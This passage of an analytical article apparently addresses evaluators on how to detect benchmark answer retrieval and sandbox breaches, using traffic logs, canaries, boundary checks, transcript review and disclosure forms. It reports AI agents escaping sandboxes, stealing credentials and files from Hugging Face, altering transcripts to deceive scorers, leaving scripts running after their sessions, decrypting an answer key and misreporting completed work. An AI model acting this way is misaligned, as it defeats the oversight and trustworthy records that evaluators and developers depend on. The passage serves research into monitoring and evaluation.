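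The evidence indicates that agents obtained private benchmark files, which may have included solutions, and that most of the agents seem to have wanted information about the scorer. None of these accounts shows that a stolen file raised a score. An evaluator should classify taking solutions as retrieval, and learning how to deceive a scorer as preparation for grader gaming. Either would be a reason to distrust the scores. The computed flags would also be a reason, even if the agents had never accessed Hugging Face.

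### How egress monitoring would have done

On the night of 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked at least one direct attempt by an agent to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package cache. The blocked attempt came more than a day before credentials were taken from the first Hugging Face server. If OpenAI logged it and someone had followed it up, the company might have stopped the runs in time. That is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone saw such a log entry.

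Traffic that went through the cache would have been harder to interpret, because the gateway would have recorded the cache as its source. Once the agents were working from the hijacked sandbox on Modal, much of their traffic to Hugging Face would not have crossed OpenAI's network, so a search of OpenAI's gateway log for Hugging Face's addresses would have missed much of the attack. This too is an inference from the routes the two companies describe.

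The cache's own records were much more revealing. The part that held the main message board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it on 20 July. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent each other. The investigators' analysis of a random sample suggested that more than 90% of the rest came from agents cheating on cyber tasks and under 5% looked like ordinary use. Anyone who read a few dozen entries would probably have seen that something was wrong.

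The 731 MB file also came back into OpenAI's environment through the cache. A size check might have flagged it, though some software packages are large too. By the time the file arrived, the agents had been inside Hugging Face for more than a day.

On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the credentials, but an evaluator could no longer assume that the tool's later records were beyond the agents' control.

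### How canaries would have done

A canary in a stored answer key would have missed the computed flags. Even a canary in a file that the agents read might never have appeared in a submission, because the agents were trying to hide any sign that they had learned a flag improperly. They also warned newcomers not to look at the computed flags.

This caution seems to have held. The agents could compute the flags for the 198 unsolved tasks, and a correct flag for any of them would have been a strong warning sign. But OpenAI says that no model has ever answered any of these tasks correctly. If that includes the July runs, no agent submitted a computed flag for those tasks.

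OpenAI could have turned the computed flags into canaries by choosing its own secret seed. A flag computed from the public default seed would then have been wrong, and an honest solver would almost certainly not have produced it. Any agent that submitted one would have revealed that it had derived the flag from the published material. But an agent that extracted a real flag from its target could have noticed the mismatch and warned other agents.

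Fake credentials would probably have worked better than fake answers. The agents searched for logins, tested them and shared them on the board, so a decoy login in the cache or on a Hugging Face server could have raised an alert the first time an agent tried it. Neither company describes using one during the incident, so this is also an inference.

### How boundary verification would have done

A script that tested only the routes the evaluator knew about would probably have passed the sandbox on 7 July. OpenAI had just rebuilt the cache and blocked the flaw the agents had used to take it over, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy had failed on 6 July. But the agents were on the internet again soon after midnight on 8 July.

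A search for what the agents had left behind would have been more useful. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used to communicate. Some of these may date from the attack of 19 July, but the message board had been in the cache since 8 July. A large share of the runs on the board ended early on 12 July, so a routine inspection of the cache then would probably have exposed the problem a week before the alert. It might not have prevented the break-in, which was already under way, but it would have shown that the scores were unsafe to use.

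A comparison of OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's finally identified the agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it could have asked whether OpenAI's servers appeared in the intrusion logs, as an evaluator might ask any benchmark host after a run. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that the cache's hostname had appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had already found the hostname by 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection three days earlier.

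## Transcript review and why it cannot vouch for the boundary

The agents that broke into Hugging Face often said openly in their reasoning what they were doing. Greenblatt and the METR researchers quote one noting that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Yet OpenAI lists no alert from these transcripts during the attack. It says its automated monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on coding agents used inside the company rather than on research runs. A reviewer can therefore find clear evidence of a breach in a transcript, but a transcript with nothing suspicious in it is much harder to interpret.

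### People, fixed rules and AI reviewers

A person reading a transcript can judge whether an agent opened a page for ordinary research or to find the answer. But the transcript of a long run can take days to read, so evaluators usually have software flag suspicious passages for people to check.

The simplest software applies a fixed rule. Han and colleagues logged every source their three search agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any web address contained "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. The rule flagged about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam for each agent, about 1% in SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 2–4% in GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

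Anyone can rerun a fixed rule on the same logs and get the same result, but the rule matches text literally. For Humanity's Last Exam, the published code looks for the lower-case letters "hle". It would match a Hugging Face page about athletes and, unless the team had converted the addresses to lower case first, miss a copy of the exam labelled "HLE". The rule also misses copies on other sites and doesn't show whether the agent used what it found.

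The 15% fall in accuracy that Han and colleagues found when they reran the test with Hugging Face blocked applies only to these flagged questions. If the fall was 15 percentage points, access to Hugging Face added about half a point to an agent's overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. That is less than the 2.2-point gap between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but Han and colleagues warn that small differences can decide which model ranks first.

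The rerun was necessary because comparing accuracy on flagged questions with accuracy on the rest can be misleading. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the flagged questions than on the others, but blocking Hugging Face lowered one agent's accuracy on the flagged ones. This suggests that the flagged questions were harder and that the leaked answers had offset the added difficulty.

Rules can also check an agent's actions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step data and programming tasks in an offline sandbox and logged every command, file read and file write. After each run, software applied fixed rules to the whole log and sorted any violations into six categories, such as reading leaked answers or tampering with the grader. A separate program outside the sandbox checked whether the result was correct, so a run could be marked correct and still contain violations.

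One task required extracting certain record numbers from a 50 MB log file, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 found one of the grader's index files, which already contained the numbers, and copied them in two calls. Under the rules, any read from the folder holding that file counts as a leak, so flagging the run did not require interpreting the model's reasoning.

Thaman checked the rules by hand on 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, in which the agent had listed a folder's contents without using them. None of the unflagged runs contained a violation, but with a sample of 50, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still be violations. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs in the standard environment, so if 6% of the remaining runs were violations, the true rate would be nearly twice as high. The manual check also can't reveal violations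 that the logging failed to capture, and Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds.

An AI reviewer can look for behaviour that is hard to express as a rule. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, and people checked every case of successful cheating it found. On 40 Cybench tasks, which CAISI had run a varying number of times, the tool found three cases of GPT-5 taking a solution from the web and one of o3 doing so. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it found two cases of o3 reading a newer version of the code.

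The tool could also distinguish between similar actions that affect a score differently. It found that Anthropic's Opus 4 had looked at later changes in some projects' histories, but never at the fix for the bug it was working on. A rule that flagged every look at later history would have grouped these runs with those in which the agent copied the fix. CAISI improved the tool as people checked its results, but warns that the tool may still have missed cases.

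### From finding the benchmark to finding the answer

Wang and colleagues combined rules, an AI reviewer and human checks to measure how close an agent came to the answer. They distinguish three grades of leakage:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include addresses associated with the benchmark or with sites that host such material.
- **Question context:** the agent opens a page containing the question or its source text, but not the answer.
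- **Explicit answer:** the agent opens a page containing both the question and the answer.

They detect metadata by matching web addresses against a list of patterns. For question context, they find the longest passage that the page shares with the question and divide its length by the question's length. They use a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to check whether the page gives the answer.

Human reviewers tested the last step. On Medbullets, a set of medical exam questions, every answer leak the AI reviewer reported was real, but it missed about one in six leaks. On the larger MedQA, the humans checked only the cases it had flagged and confirmed about 95% of them, so its miss rate there is unknown.

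Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that exposes its full search record. The table shows the share of questions in six medical benchmarks with each kind of leak, calculated from their counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Search results included benchmark metadata | Agent retrieved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 8% |
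| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 48% | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 1% |

Anyone who monitors only web addresses would overestimate how often the agent retrieved answers, as the last two columns show. On MedXpertQA, 41% of questions produced a suspicious address, but the agent retrieved the answer to only about 1%. Metadata alone was also a poor guide to inflated scores. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with suspicious addresses than on those without. Retrieving the answer had a clearer effect. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of questions right when it had retrieved the answer, compared with 84% when it had found only metadata.

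Wang and colleagues estimate from Humanity's Last Exam that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%. This appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions with no suspicious addresses. The comparison assumes that questions with and without suspicious addresses are equally hard. Retrieval also may not explain the whole difference, because the agent retrieved only three of the 149 answers, which could have added at most two points unless the reviewer missed others. The same subtraction on MedMCQA gives a negative number. The 4% is therefore a rough estimate for a small set of questions.

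Commercial agents are harder to review because they usually provide only a final summary and a list of the pages they visited. On the first 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so finding the answer can't have affected its score on most of those 60 questions. But without a record of its searches, a reviewer can't tell what the agent was looking for when it opened those pages.

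### The BrowseComp case

In March 2026, Anthropic reported a case in which the model's reasoning was especially informative. The company was testing Claude Opus 4.6 on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model suspected that its question came from a test and went through a list of known benchmarks to find which one. It ruled out GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, then identified BrowseComp, downloaded a copy of the encrypted answer key from Hugging Face and decrypted it.

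A traffic log might have recorded a visit to a code repository and a download from a dataset site, neither unusual for an agent doing web research, but the transcript shows that the model was looking for the answer key.

Anthropic's first automated review missed some cases in which the model had reached answers in unintended ways. According to Anthropic's list of changes to the Opus 4.6 system card, an improved review found three more such cases in the model's best single-agent run. Anthropic marked those answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

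The improved review also flagged 11 cases in a multi-agent test. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

### The argument for separate records

These reviews all assume that the transcript is a fair record of the run. That assumption is least safe when the evaluator is checking whether the agent broke out of its sandbox.

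The model writes the reasoning and tool calls in a transcript, and the sandbox returns the tool outputs, so much of the transcript originates within the agent's reach. An agent that has crossed the boundary may control the software that carries out tool calls or the place where the harness stores its records. The more control it has gained, the more of the transcript it may be able to change, so a clean transcript is weaker evidence against a serious breach than against a minor one.

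Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a run breached the boundary, and that the review passes 95% of honest runs. If the review catches 90% of ordinary breaches, a clean result lowers the chance of a breach from 5% to about 0.6%. If the agent could alter the transcript, so that the review catches only 20% of breaches, the same clean result barely lowers the chance, from 5% to about 4.2%.

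The argument has a limit. An agent has to get through the boundary before it can use any control beyond it, so the transcript may still contain its earlier steps, such as the search for a weakness. Whether those entries survive depends on where the harness stores them and whether the agent can edit them later.

Some parts of the transcript are also more reliable than others. If the model runs on a separate server, that server can record the model's reasoning and tool calls before the sandbox receives the calls. An agent that controls its sandbox could then falsify the outputs the sandbox returns, but it couldn't change the server's record of the calls. That record still doesn't prove that the sandbox carried out the calls correctly.

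### Altered records in the July runs

The July 2026 incident is a good test of this argument because many of the agents wanted to deceive the AI scorer they expected to read their transcripts. Greenblatt and the METR researchers found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset clearly expressed an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier counts came to about 50%, using looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

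Some of the agents succeeded in altering tool-call records. Greenblatt and the METR researchers found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and all the alterations they found were small, obvious tests. In one, the output was a word that the recorded command could not have produced.

The true share is probably somewhat higher. The AI reviewers that searched for altered records missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators also looked for subtler alterations and for agents that had altered many tool calls for some larger goal, and found neither. They can't rule out either one, because a good enough alteration would be undetectable. But they argue that the gap between crude tests and perfect concealment is large, and that they would have expected to see some cases in between.

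The agents' preparations for altering a transcript were still visible in it, so a careful reader could identify the point after which the record was unreliable. Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries that showed they had already seen a computed flag, but the investigators found no case in which one succeeded by 13 July. They can't say whether any succeeded in the following week, when agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's own systems.

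OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, saying that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. It also reports little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

These accounts may refer to different logs. Some agents could edit or delete logs inside their own containers, but they and the investigators concluded that those logs were not the official record. If OpenAI means only that such edits never reached its official record, the accounts are compatible. But the 96 altered transcripts came from the set that OpenAI gave the investigators, who assumed that a real scorer would have read transcripts like these. If OpenAI's graders and monitors read the same transcripts, its statement is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding.

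OpenAI and the investigators could also mean different things by "affecting" a log. A transcript can accurately record what the sandbox sent back to the model even though the sandbox did something else. OpenAI could then be right that nobody had edited the log, and the investigators right that its contents were false. The two documents don't show whether this explains the difference. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI doesn't specify which logs it means or how the false outputs fit its statement.

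On either reading, access controls on the transcript can stop an agent from rewriting it afterwards, but they can't stop a compromised sandbox from supplying false outputs to it. Detecting false outputs requires a record of what happened outside the sandbox, such as a log of the requests that reached another service.

### Gaps without tampering

Transcripts can also be incomplete for ordinary reasons. Most of the transcripts that Greenblatt and the METR researchers examined were missing a small part of the agent's activity, in some cases because the agent's container had reset and wiped recent entries. An unknown number also seem to end before the run did.

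The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Boundary verification requires comparing a transcript with outside logs, so an evaluator needs a harness that records the time of each action from the start.

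A transcript may also contain the command that starts a background program but nothing about what the program does later. In July, some agents left scripts running to send information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped. The investigators counted 351 messages connected with these scripts. A reviewer could find the preparations in a transcript, but would have to check the message board to learn whether a script had worked.

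Reviewers also have to depend on AI because there is so much text. Most of the July transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days, and their AI reviewers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, of which people could check only a small part.

Some of the errors were serious. One AI reviewer left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. A third reviewed a case in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change an innocent description. The reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When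 the investigators asked another AI reviewer to look again, it suggested that the original summary might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change.

The investigators think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but they say people couldn't have done the whole review in the time available. An evaluator who reports a "clean" transcript therefore needs to say who or what read it and how many known cases that reviewer missed in testing.

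### Verdicts from records the agent can't change

An evaluator can design a test whose results don't depend on the agent's account. Dhuri (2026) did this in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* to find out whether coding agents are controlled by a rules file, a page of written instructions that an agent reads when it works on a software project. Dhuri gave four agents programming tasks with and without such a file, and gave three of the agents tasks that might give them an incentive to break a rule.

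Dhuri based every verdict on four records that the agents couldn't change: the results of hidden tests, the changes to the code, the request log of a mock web service, and the log of a gate that blocked forbidden requests to that service and recorded each attempt. Dhuri treated anything the agents wrote about their own work as a claim to check.

The difference between claims and results was sometimes large. With the rules file, OpenAI's Codex CLI reported in 11 of 36 steps that the task was complete and all tests passed, although its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. Its statement about the tests was true, because the tests it had written itself did pass. It had followed a line in the rules file that conflicted with the task, and its own tests reflected the same choice. An evaluator who read only the transcript could have accepted the result even though nobody had tampered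 with anything. (The 11 steps came from just four projects, and later steps built on earlier ones, so they don't show how often this happens.)

The gate's log recorded attempts to break the rules, so no one had to interpret what an agent had written to detect them. Agents made forbidden requests in five of the 90 steps behind the gate, and the gate blocked all of them. Such requests reached the mock service in seven of a separate set of 45 runs without the gate.

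The study also gives evaluators a reason to keep transcripts. To check whether any agent had read the hidden tests, Dhuri searched the transcripts and code changes from 807 steps for the locations of the protected files. The search found six matches, none of which was an actual read. In another run, an agent printed four companies' access keys, which the harness had left in the sandbox by mistake. None of the keys appeared in a request to the gate or the mock service, so the logs from those two systems contained no sign that the agent had seen them.

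### What transcripts add

Outside records are better evidence than transcripts that a boundary held, but they often can't show what an agent was trying to do or how it used what it obtained. In July, traffic and server logs could show agents entering Hugging Face and downloading private files, but investigators needed the transcripts to conclude that most of the agents wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Evaluators need that kind of information to tell whether an agent was retrieving answers or preparing to game the grader, and whether a downloaded answer influenced the submission.

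Transcripts can also provide an early warning. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have detected the initial activity in July and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company has extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If the staff on call can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run.

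The claim is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. OpenAI also reports that the models were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. But OpenAI designed the current system after studying the incident, and its report doesn't say how many false alarms the system produces or how often it misses new kinds of breach. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June didn't stop the ExploitGym run.

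The agents' openness may not last either. They tried to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to hide their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. The investigators suggest this may be connected with OpenAI's policy of trying not to train models on the content of their reasoning. Other models may write down less of their reasoning. In Thaman's tests, 28% of violations by models that exposed their reasoning came with no explicit explanation. A monitor that looked only for stated intentions would have missed those, although the commands were still in the log.

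## Combining the evidence and recording it with the score

Traffic logs, canaries and boundary checks each provide different evidence about a run. An evaluator who has all three needs to work out whether the agent tried to reach the answers, whether it got them, and whether it used them in its submission.

| Finding | Attempt | Access | Use in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy refused a request to a site that holds the answers | Likely, unless background software sent the request | Not shown | Not shown |
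| The agent connected to the benchmark's host | Likely, unless the task or harness needed the site | Possible; shown if the downloaded content matches the answer key | Not shown |
| A canary appeared in the submission | Not shown, because the agent may have found the key by accident | Shown, if the evaluator can rule out chance and training | Shown for a planted answer, but only on that question |
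| A boundary check failed | Not shown | Possible, because a route was open | Not shown |
| All three methods found nothing | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |

Findings that prove little separately can be conclusive together. Suppose a probe after the run shows that the sandbox could read a backup folder containing a copy of the answer key. That alone is no evidence that the agent opened the folder. If the submission also contains several planted answers that exist only in the backup copy, the evaluator knows that the agent read the key in that folder and used it.

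One finding can also undermine another. If the probe reached an outside website but the gateway didn't log the connection, then a log with no outside connections from the agent's run is little evidence that the agent made none.

### How much a quiet result is worth

How strongly a negative result counts against answer retrieval depends on how often each method would have caught a real case. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the example assumes that neither method raises false alarms.

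Suppose the agent retrieves answers in 500 of 10,000 runs, or 5%. A network sensor detects 80% of these cases and misses the other 100. The log shows no alert for those 100 runs or for any of the 9,500 runs without retrieval, so the chance that a run with no alert involved retrieval is 100 in 9,600, or about 1.0%. A canary that detects 60% of cases, whether or not the sensor detected them, would find 60 of the remaining 100. The chance that a run flagged by neither method involved retrieval is then 40 in 9,540, or about 0.4%.

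The calculation changes if both methods miss the same route. Suppose that in 400 of the 500 cases the agent copied an online answer key containing canaries, and in the other 100 it read the real fix in the project history on disk. The sensor catches all 400 online cases, and the canary catches 300 of them. Neither can catch the other 100, because reading a file on disk creates no network traffic and the real fix contains no canary. The catch rates are still 80% and 60%, but if the sensor has found nothing, a negative canary check doesn't make retrieval any less likely.

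| Evidence so far | Undetected cases per 10,000 runs | Chance of retrieval in a quiet run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 5.0% |
| Quiet network log | 100 | 1.0% |
| Quiet log and no canary, with independent misses | 40 | 0.4% |
| Quiet log and no canary, with misses on the same route | 100 | 1.0% |

An evaluator should therefore choose a second method that covers what the first one misses. Here, searching the sandbox's files for later project history would help more than a second canary. Methods that miss the same cases are a particular problem when an agent breaks out of its sandbox, since an agent that can bypass the proxy may also be able to recognise a canary.

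The final chance of retrieval also depends on the chance assumed before the checks. Jain found that Opus 4.8 had taken the fix from the public web in more than half of its SWE-Bench-Pro runs. If the initial chance is 60%, it is still about 11% after the same two checks find nothing, assuming their misses are independent.

Evaluators can estimate the catch rates by telling an agent to retrieve answers and counting how often they detect it, but a small trial gives only a rough figure. If the sensor catches 16 of 20 deliberate retrievals, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If the chance of retrieval was 5% before checking the log, a log showing no retrieval would lower it to between 0.3% and 2.3%.

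False alarms mainly affect positive findings. If the canary test wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, a match raises the chance of retrieval from 5% to about 76%. If the network log shows no sign of retrieval and the two methods are independent, a match raises the chance to only about 39%, and the evaluator should look for another explanation before throwing out the score.

### A disclosure form with one status for retrieval

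Readers of a benchmark score rarely see this evidence. Angulo and colleagues designed a short form for evaluators to publish with each score. It has four fields: scores for subgroups of the test, the harness and effort used to get the result, contamination, and whether others can generate fresh test items.

The contamination field has five entries. Four concern training data, which may contain the test items themselves, their source documents, the outcome of an event the model is supposed to predict, or many similar items. The fifth is retrieval during the run, which Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination.

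Each entry gets one of four statuses: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. An evaluator who enters "unknown" should say whether the matter couldn't be verified, wasn't checked or is confidential. Outsiders often can't verify what a developer's training data contained, but evaluators have the transcripts of their own runs, so for retrieval "unknown" usually means that nobody checked.

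The evaluator first assigns a status to each of the three retrieval routes: answers in the environment, answers on the web, and answers that the agent can reach only by defeating the isolation. A route is "not applicable" if the run had no such channel, so all three are "not applicable" for a model that answers from memory, without tools or files. Retrieval as a whole is "controlled" only if every applicable route is "controlled", and "not controlled" if any applicable route is "not controlled". Otherwise it is "unknown".

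An evaluator can close the first two routes before the run by removing answers from the sandbox and cutting off network access. Angulo and colleagues hold that nothing prevents a breach of the isolation, so an evaluator can only detect one. The breach route therefore counts as controlled only if the evaluator records boundary monitoring, which the form classifies as detection rather than prevention. Transcript review isn't enough, because an agent that broke out may have altered the transcript. Telling the model not to look for answers doesn't count as a control on any route, because the result would then depend on whether the model obeys.

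The rule requires monitoring but doesn't set a minimum amount. Some monitoring may not be enough. OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, yet agents still broke into Hugging Face in July. The rule also doesn't specify a status for a run in which monitoring found a breach. "Not controlled" seems the only sensible entry, with a note on what the agent was after. Angulo and colleagues ask for such a note because an agent may break out to learn about the scorer instead of the answers. They add that "controlled" doesn't guarantee that the agent left the grader alone, which needs a separate record.

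The rule is also as strict for weak models as for strong ones, so a small model that could never escape a sandbox still gets "unknown" without boundary monitoring. That seems excessive, although an evaluator could use the note to report the model's result on a sandbox escape test.

### A record with the network off

Angulo and colleagues include a sample record for an agent tested on a clinical genomics benchmark. They mark retrieval as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. In the same entry, they note that there was no boundary monitoring.

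With the network off, the web route is closed. Transcript review is evidence about the environment route, because a reviewer could see the agent opening a file that contained answers. The abridged record doesn't mention clearing the sandbox of such files, though, so a strict reader might call this route unknown. There is no evidence about the breach route, so it is unknown. No route is known to be uncontrolled, but at least one is unknown, so the retrieval status should be "unknown". Angulo and colleagues reach the same result, and their validator, a program that checks completed forms, flags the original entry.

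The record mentions a canary string only as a control on test items leaking into training data. That control doesn't show whether the agent read the answer key during the run.

A fuller entry, for a hypothetical test in which agents repair bugs in open-source libraries, might look like this:

| Route | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Controlled | Search of the sandbox files before the runs found no later project history or reference patches |
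| Web | Controlled | Network rules allowed only a package mirror frozen at the date of each bug and a model service with web tools off; probes confirmed both limits |
| Breach | Controlled (detection only) | Gateway log complete for all runs, with no unexplained traffic; probes after the runs could not reach forbidden destinations; no canary matches |
| Retrieval overall | Controlled | Every applicable route controlled |

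If the gateway had stopped logging for two hours, the breach route and the overall status would both have been "unknown", even if no agent had done anything wrong. If the mirror had offered a corrected release of one library, the web route would have been "not controlled", whether or not an agent had downloaded it. Because the status describes the evaluator's controls and not the agent's behaviour, the evaluator also has to report any retrieval that the controls detected.

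A published score usually combines many runs, and a single status can hide how many of them had a problem. Suppose the test has 500 equally weighted tasks, each run once, and the gateway log is missing for ten runs. The overall status is "unknown", but those ten runs can change the score by at most two percentage points. If the number of affected runs is published with the score, readers can see that most of the score has good evidence behind it.

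### What published reports disclose

Angulo and colleagues studied how much of this information evaluators already publish. They had two outside coders read system cards (developers' reports on new models), benchmark papers and reports by third-party evaluators. The final sample had 38 documents. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document's main text and recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each item on the form.

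The question about retrieval applied to 21 of the 38 documents, because in the others the model had no access to anything outside itself. Only one of the 21 (5%) fully reported a control on retrieval. Eight (38%) at least mentioned one: four of the nine system cards, two of the five benchmark papers and two of the seven third-party reports.

Even the 5% comes from a single document, a third-party report from the pilot phase of the audit, and the rate drops to zero without the pilot documents. Only one coder scored that report, because the other thought it should be excluded.

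The coders also often disagreed about retrieval. In the main part of the audit, they gave the same code to 55% of the 29 documents. Their score on AC2, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.50, below the minimum of 0.6 that Angulo and colleagues had set before coding began. The share of documents with full reporting could be from 0% to 45%, depending on how one resolves the disputed cases.

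Many of the disagreements were about whether the question applied. One coder marked it "not applicable" for several agents that clearly had a code repository or other tools to search. Midway through, both coders received the same written clarification, but 18 disagreements remained, 10 of them about applicability. Angulo and colleagues responded by writing the rule for the three routes.

The audit gave a document full marks for describing any one of four controls: limits on network access, removal of answers from the environment, transcript review or boundary monitoring. Its headline rate therefore doesn't measure boundary monitoring. In the coding manual's worked example, a system card gets full marks for stating that network access was disabled. On the disclosure form, the same statement would produce "unknown" if the model had a sandbox.

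The rate implies that at most one of the 21 documents fully described boundary monitoring, since any that did would have earned full marks. The coders noted which controls each document described, so boundary monitoring could be counted separately, but the paper doesn't report that count. That limit of one also applies only to the first score in each document, so a system card that described network monitoring for a later cybersecurity test would have received no credit for it.

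Angulo and colleagues chose the lenient standard because requiring all four controls would have given nearly every document a zero, which would have shown little about how well coders agreed. That choice makes sense for testing a coding scheme, but the 5% is not a reliable estimate of the share of evaluators who monitor the boundary.

### What other reporting standards request

Three other recent proposals cover some of the same material. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. None of the criteria concerns contamination, but developers have to state whether the model had tools such as web search and describe the environment in which an agent worked. A reader can use this to judge whether retrieval was possible, but not whether it happened.

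*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 against these criteria. It is the nearest precedent for the audit by Angulo and colleagues, but the criteria omit contamination, so it can't show how often such reports address retrieval.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest of the three projects, a public database of about 102,000 benchmark results built on a reporting framework drawn from 52 papers. The framework lists contamination among the matters to settle before a test is run. Angulo and colleagues rightly object that a check completed beforehand can't establish what an agent did during the run, but the framework also covers the run itself. For that stage it calls for full logs, including tool use and failures, so that an outsider could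 reconstruct what happened. Those logs could reveal many lookups, though the framework doesn't specifically request network logs or boundary checks.

The database has no dedicated field for network access or boundary checks either, although evaluators could enter them as free-form details. Adding a field wouldn't ensure that anyone filled it in. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. For these, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside parties supplied 16.6%.

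OpenAI gave more attention to retrieval in its advice to outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026). It counts answers a model can find during a test, for instance by browsing, as contamination. It asks evaluators to review samples for such problems in every assessment and to report how confirmed cases affected the score.

OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4 as an example of such an adjustment. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR disqualified successes that came from reward hacking. An evaluator who finds answer retrieval could likewise publish the score with and without the affected runs.

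But the playbook doesn't call for network logs or other evidence that the boundary held. Its specific advice on contamination is to prefer private or new tasks and to test whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. That test can reveal what a model learned in training, but not what it looks up later. Neither measure would detect the kind of breach that OpenAI reported in August from tests by two outside partners.

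OpenAI's categories could also split the evidence across three headings, so a reader looking for every case of retrieval might have to search all of them. The playbook treats answers found by browsing as contamination, but it treats answers exposed in hidden files or a project's history as "broken problems". Angulo and colleagues point out that OpenAI's later report on the July incident classes web searches for benchmark solutions as reward hacking.

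| Proposal | Information about retrieval | Evidence that the boundary held |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | The model's tools and working environment | Not requested |
| Reuel and colleagues | Contamination checks before the run; full logs of the run | Not specifically requested |
| OpenAI's playbook | Checks for answers found during the run, and their effect on the score | Not requested |
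| Angulo and colleagues | A status based on the three routes | Required for "controlled" if a breach was possible |

Evaluators can combine these proposals. Angulo and colleagues designed their form to accompany a fuller report, and evaluators can refer to an existing STREAM or Evaluation Cards record instead of repeating harness details. The most useful addition from the playbook would be the effect of confirmed retrieval on the score, since the form's status doesn't include it.

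### Can readers trust the entries?

The evaluator fills in the form, and an evaluator who also developed the model has an interest in a high score. Angulo and colleagues accept that the form can't prevent false entries, though it makes missing ones easier to notice. Others can also check specific claims. If an evaluator states that the gateway log was complete for all 500 runs, an auditor can ask to see the log. Publishing a hash of the log with the score would let the auditor confirm that nobody had edited the log since, but not that it was accurate when published.

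Evaluators could also treat the form as a formality. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that five types of contamination give evaluators five places to write "controlled" without evidence, and that an empty ritual would be worse than no standard. Their validator flags a claim with no evidence attached, but it can't measure the quality of the monitoring.

Precise questions would help because an evaluator who hadn't done the monitoring would find them hard to answer without lying. McCaslin and colleagues faced a similar problem and replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed, with narrower ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. For boundary monitoring, a form could ask which network paths had a working sensor throughout the run, when the probes ran, and whether requests to permitted destinations succeeded.

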